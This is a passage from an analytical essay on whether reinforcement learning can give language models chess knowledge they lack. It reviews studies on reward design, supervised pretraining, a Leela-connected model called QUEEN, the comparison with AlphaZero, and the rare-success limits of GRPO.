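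Some of that success may have come from the notation. The list of legal moves used standard chess notation, which marks a check with "+" and a checkmate with "#". In one published answer, the trained 3-billion-parameter model placed the black king in the centre of the board when it was in a corner, but still chose the winning move, which the list marked as checkmate. Hwang and colleagues found that the models did much worse with a notation that names only the two squares of a move. They suspected that this notation is rarer in pretraining data, but it also omits the check and checkmate marks.

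### The case for missing knowledge

Hwang and colleagues first tested whether the models had stopped improving because they reasoned badly. They fine-tuned two of the models on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3 and then repeated the reinforcement learning. The models' reasoning became more thorough, but the 7-billion-parameter model plateaued at a similar level and the 8-billion-parameter one did worse than before.

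They then tested the models' basic understanding of chess with two tasks. In the first, the model received a position and up to five moves, and had to write out the resulting position. All six models (the three above, each with and without training to follow instructions) scored 0.0%. In the second, the model had to pick the better of two moves. The instruction-trained versions scored between 52.0% and 53.7%, barely better than guessing, and the other three scored lower, perhaps because they often answered in the wrong format. In a further experiment, the models learned nothing meaningful when the prompt didn't list the legal moves.

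Hwang and colleagues concluded that the models know too little chess for reinforcement to build on, and that reinforcement only amplifies abilities a model already has. The first claim is well supported. The second doesn't follow, because the published test scores come from models that had not yet trained on chess, so they can't show whether reinforcement supplied any of the missing knowledge. Repeating the tests after training would have been a simple check. The first task is also scored very strictly, since a model that misplaces one pawn gets the same score as one that can't read the board at all.

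### Fewer false checkmates, but no better moves

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, compared a model before and after reinforcement. He first trained Qwen3-14B to imitate moves with written explanations in 12,002 positions. He then replaced part of each explanation with four "silent thoughts", lists of numbers that the model feeds back to itself without turning them into words. Finally, he trained the model by reinforcement, using GRPO. An illegal move, an unreadable answer or a false claim of checkmate received a reward of −1. A legal move received e^(−loss/120), where the loss is how far the move falls short of Stockfish's best, in hundredths of a pawn. A move one pawn worse than Stockfish's best therefore received about 0.43.

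The table gives results for 100 test positions:

| Training | Legal moves | False checkmate claims | Matches with Stockfish's top move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38 | 28 | 9 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 52 | 0 | 10 |
| Imitation with silent thoughts | 48 | 19 | 10 |
| Imitation with silent thoughts, then reinforcement | 61 | 0 | 9 |

Legal moves probably rose mostly because the false checkmate claims stopped. Before reinforcement, the model with silent thoughts claimed checkmate in 19 positions. An audit found that none of its 48 legal moves came from those answers, so it moved legally in 48 of the other 81 positions, or 59%. After reinforcement, it moved legally in 61% of all 100 positions. Reinforcement seems to have stopped the false claims without teaching the model much more about how the pieces move. The model may not have learned to recognise checkmate either, because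 none of the test positions was checkmate and it could avoid every false claim by never claiming it.

The sample is small. When Kshirsagar tested the final model on 1,000 positions, 56.7% of its moves were legal, and it falsely claimed checkmate five times. Counting matches with the top move is also a coarse measure of quality, because it treats the second-best move the same as a blunder.

Kshirsagar also tested whether the model uses its silent thoughts by changing them while it chose a move. Replacing them with the same fixed numbers for every position, or with random noise of the same size, made almost no difference before or after reinforcement. Removing them made performance slightly worse. Replacing them with zeros, which the model had never encountered, cut the share of legal moves to 1% before reinforcement and 9% after. The improvement therefore lies in the network's weights, not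 in any analysis of the position in the silent thoughts.

### Teaching chess before reinforcement

If missing knowledge caused the plateau, supplying it before reinforcement learning should help. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on conversations about chess and on selected answers from games between language models, then applied GRPO with rewards based on Stockfish's analysis.

| Measure | Before chess training | After supervised training | After reinforcement |
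|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves, with no list provided | 9.8% | 66.3% | 87.6% |
| Moves among Stockfish's top three, with a list | 13.4% | 23.4% | 40.2% |
| Accuracy when listing a piece's legal moves | 14.1% | 51.9% | 52.6% |

Random moves are among the top three 14.8% of the time, so the model started no better than chance. Reinforcement learning then improved its choice of moves more than supervised training had. The model also played legal moves much more often, but its ability to list a piece's legal moves hardly improved. One explanation is that the model learned to stick to moves it already knew were legal, which would count as amplification.

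In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) used the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, one of Hwang and colleagues' models. They first trained it on tens of millions of tokens (word fragments) of chess data, mostly strong moves and lines of play. Reinforcement learning then made good moves more frequent and bad ones less frequent. It also reduced false statements about the board, even though the reward did not penalise them. Models that scored higher before reinforcement learning tended to score higher afterwards.

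This suggests that Hwang and colleagues' 1,000 examples were too few, or of the wrong kind. Dionisopoulos and colleagues got their best results from data that was almost entirely moves, with little prose. But training on single best moves meant that, after reinforcement, the model's written reasoning often had little to do with the move it chose. A model's explanation of a good move is therefore poor evidence of what it knows.

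Neither study ran reinforcement learning on the same model without the supervised stage, so the studies show that prior knowledge helps but not that it is necessary for reinforcement learning.

### A chess network inside a language model

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a 4-billion-parameter model that receives its chess knowledge more directly. It joins a general language model to a Leela Chess Zero network through new connections, which let the language model use the chess network's activations at many layers. Bhaskar and colleagues froze both networks and trained the connections on questions about the board, such as which pieces are on the g-file or which moves give check. Later questions covered positions up to eight moves ahead.

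QUEEN was rated 1782 after learning from explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol. It then improved over seven rounds. In each round, it proposed three promising moves for a position and analysed what would follow each one. Another language model combined these analyses into a single explanation, which QUEEN then trained on. After the seventh round it was rated 2697, compared with 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2730 for the median grandmaster on Lichess.

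This loop resembles AlphaZero's, but it uses supervised training with no reward, and it relies on Stockfish in every round. If all three proposed moves are mistakes, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst of them. Bhaskar and colleagues also discard new explanations that recommend an illegal move or one that Stockfish rates below the original. The 915-point rise therefore doesn't show what a language model can teach itself.

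To measure the value of the supplied knowledge, they removed parts of the system and tested it before the seven rounds:

| Version | Elo rating | Puzzles where the first move is not a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Text description instead of the chess network | 514 | 9.7% |
| Chess network, but no training on board questions | 514 | 1.3% |

A rating of 514 seems to be what a model gets for losing all 32 test games, so the true strength of the weaker versions could be lower. Access to an expert network was useless until the language model had learned to read it. Bhaskar and colleagues did not put the version without the chess network through the seven rounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could catch up. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of chess knowledge from that of a better representation of the board, because the chess network provides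 both. Connecting an untrained chess network would have helped to separate them.

QUEEN doesn't simply copy the moves of Leela's network. In positions with at least five moves of similar strength, it chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time, although disagreement is likely in such positions. Since Leela's networks learn from self-play games, much of the knowledge supplied to QUEEN presumably originally came from reinforcement learning.

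### Why AlphaZero could start from nothing

AlphaZero disproves the general claim that reinforcement can't supply missing domain knowledge. Its training differed from Hwang and colleagues' in many ways, and the chess experiments isolate only some of them:

| Difference | AlphaZero | Hwang and colleagues' models | Isolated in these chess experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 44 million games | 19,200 positions, eight attempts each | No |
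| Search during training | 800 simulations per move | None | No |
| Board encoding | Grids with the layout of the board | A line of text | Only between text formats |
| Exploration | Random noise added to the search | Chance variation between answers | Yes |
| Size | Roughly 24 million weights in the main body | 3 to 8 billion parameters | Partly |

The language models saw fewer positions in training than AlphaZero did in its first five training steps, and AlphaZero's opening moves were still almost random after 25,000 steps. AlphaZero would also have seemed unable to learn chess if its training had stopped after five steps. But the language models had much more informative rewards, and their scores had stopped rising, so more of the same training might not have helped. Self-play also makes the task harder as the agent improves, which *Learning to Play* describes as a natural curriculum,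 whereas the language models trained on a fixed collection of puzzles.

Search matters because it can find moves that the network would rarely choose, as it seems to have done in Hex. GRPO, by contrast, can only compare answers that the model itself produces.

The board encoding makes the language model's task harder too. In the text format, "3PN3" stands for a row with three empty squares, a white pawn, a white knight and three empty squares. A model has to count to locate the knight, and squares that touch on the board can be far apart in the text. Hwang and colleagues found that replacing the position with a list of the game's moves, or giving both, made little difference, but they did not try showing the board as a grid.

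Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, tested exploration in a similar setup. When none of a model's eight answers was the best move, they removed the moves it had already tried from the list of allowed moves and let it try again, for up to four rounds. With the same total number of attempts, this method led to higher puzzle accuracy than ordinary GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. Their notation had no marks for check or checkmate, so these can't explain the result. At least part of the apparent lack of knowledge is therefore a failure to try enough different moves. The method gets some help from Stockfish, which determines when the model has found the best move and can stop.

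More parameters are no substitute for chess experience. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) cites a 50-million-parameter model that learned from a few million game records and plays legal moves 99.8% of the time. Kshirsagar's model is 280 times as large but plays legal moves only about 60% of the time. Because the small model had domain pretraining, it shows how much the data matters but not what reinforcement learning can do alone.

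### When the right answer is rare

Evidence from outside chess also supports the claim that reinforcement only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Yue and colleagues in which models trained by reinforcement did better on the first attempt, but the original models solved as many problems or more when allowed many attempts.

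In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how rare the right answer can be before reinforcement fails. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games in an invented puzzle world, where a key usually opens a chest. If the key fails twice, the best choice is to switch to another tool. They controlled how often the training games showed this switch, then trained the models further with a version of GRPO.

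Reinforcement usually taught the switch when the training games had shown it often enough. When they had shown it in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and the switch became even rarer. The best predictor of success was the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch:

expected successful groups = Σ [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

Here p is the chance that a single attempt switches and wins, N is the number of attempts in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. A run with about 35 successful groups had an even chance of learning. With p = 0.001 and groups of eight, getting 35 successful groups takes about 4,400 groups in total. If p is a hundred times smaller, it takes about 440,000.

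Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then took the runs in which the switch had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions and trained them four or eight times as long, and 15 of 20 learned it. The limit had been the amount of training rather than reinforcement itself. The number 35 may not apply to chess, and these models had already learned their puzzle world in pretraining. But the result shows how amplification can produce a skill that a model had almost never displayed.

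Sun and colleagues provide stronger evidence of learning in an unfamiliar game. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured symbols on their tapes. They invented a programming language for the factories and new families of puzzles, so pretraining could not have included solutions. On one family, Qwen3-4B solved none of the test puzzles with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on 742 training puzzles, it solved all 100 test puzzles.

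Rewarding only complete solutions failed because no attempt succeeded. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding the model for the share of test cases that its factory handled correctly. With this partial credit, which isn't possible for parity in Nim, the model improved until it occasionally produced a complete solution. They then rewarded only complete solutions.

The model had no examples of solved puzzles, so it gained the skill through reinforcement, but it could already write programs and follow written rules. Manufactoria also has no opponent, so this result isn't evidence that a language model could learn a game like chess in the same way. In separate programming tasks about bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems, but did much worse on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

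The Manufactoria result also weakens the evidence from the chess plateau. After the switch to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before it rose sharply, while Hwang and colleagues trained for only 150 steps in total.
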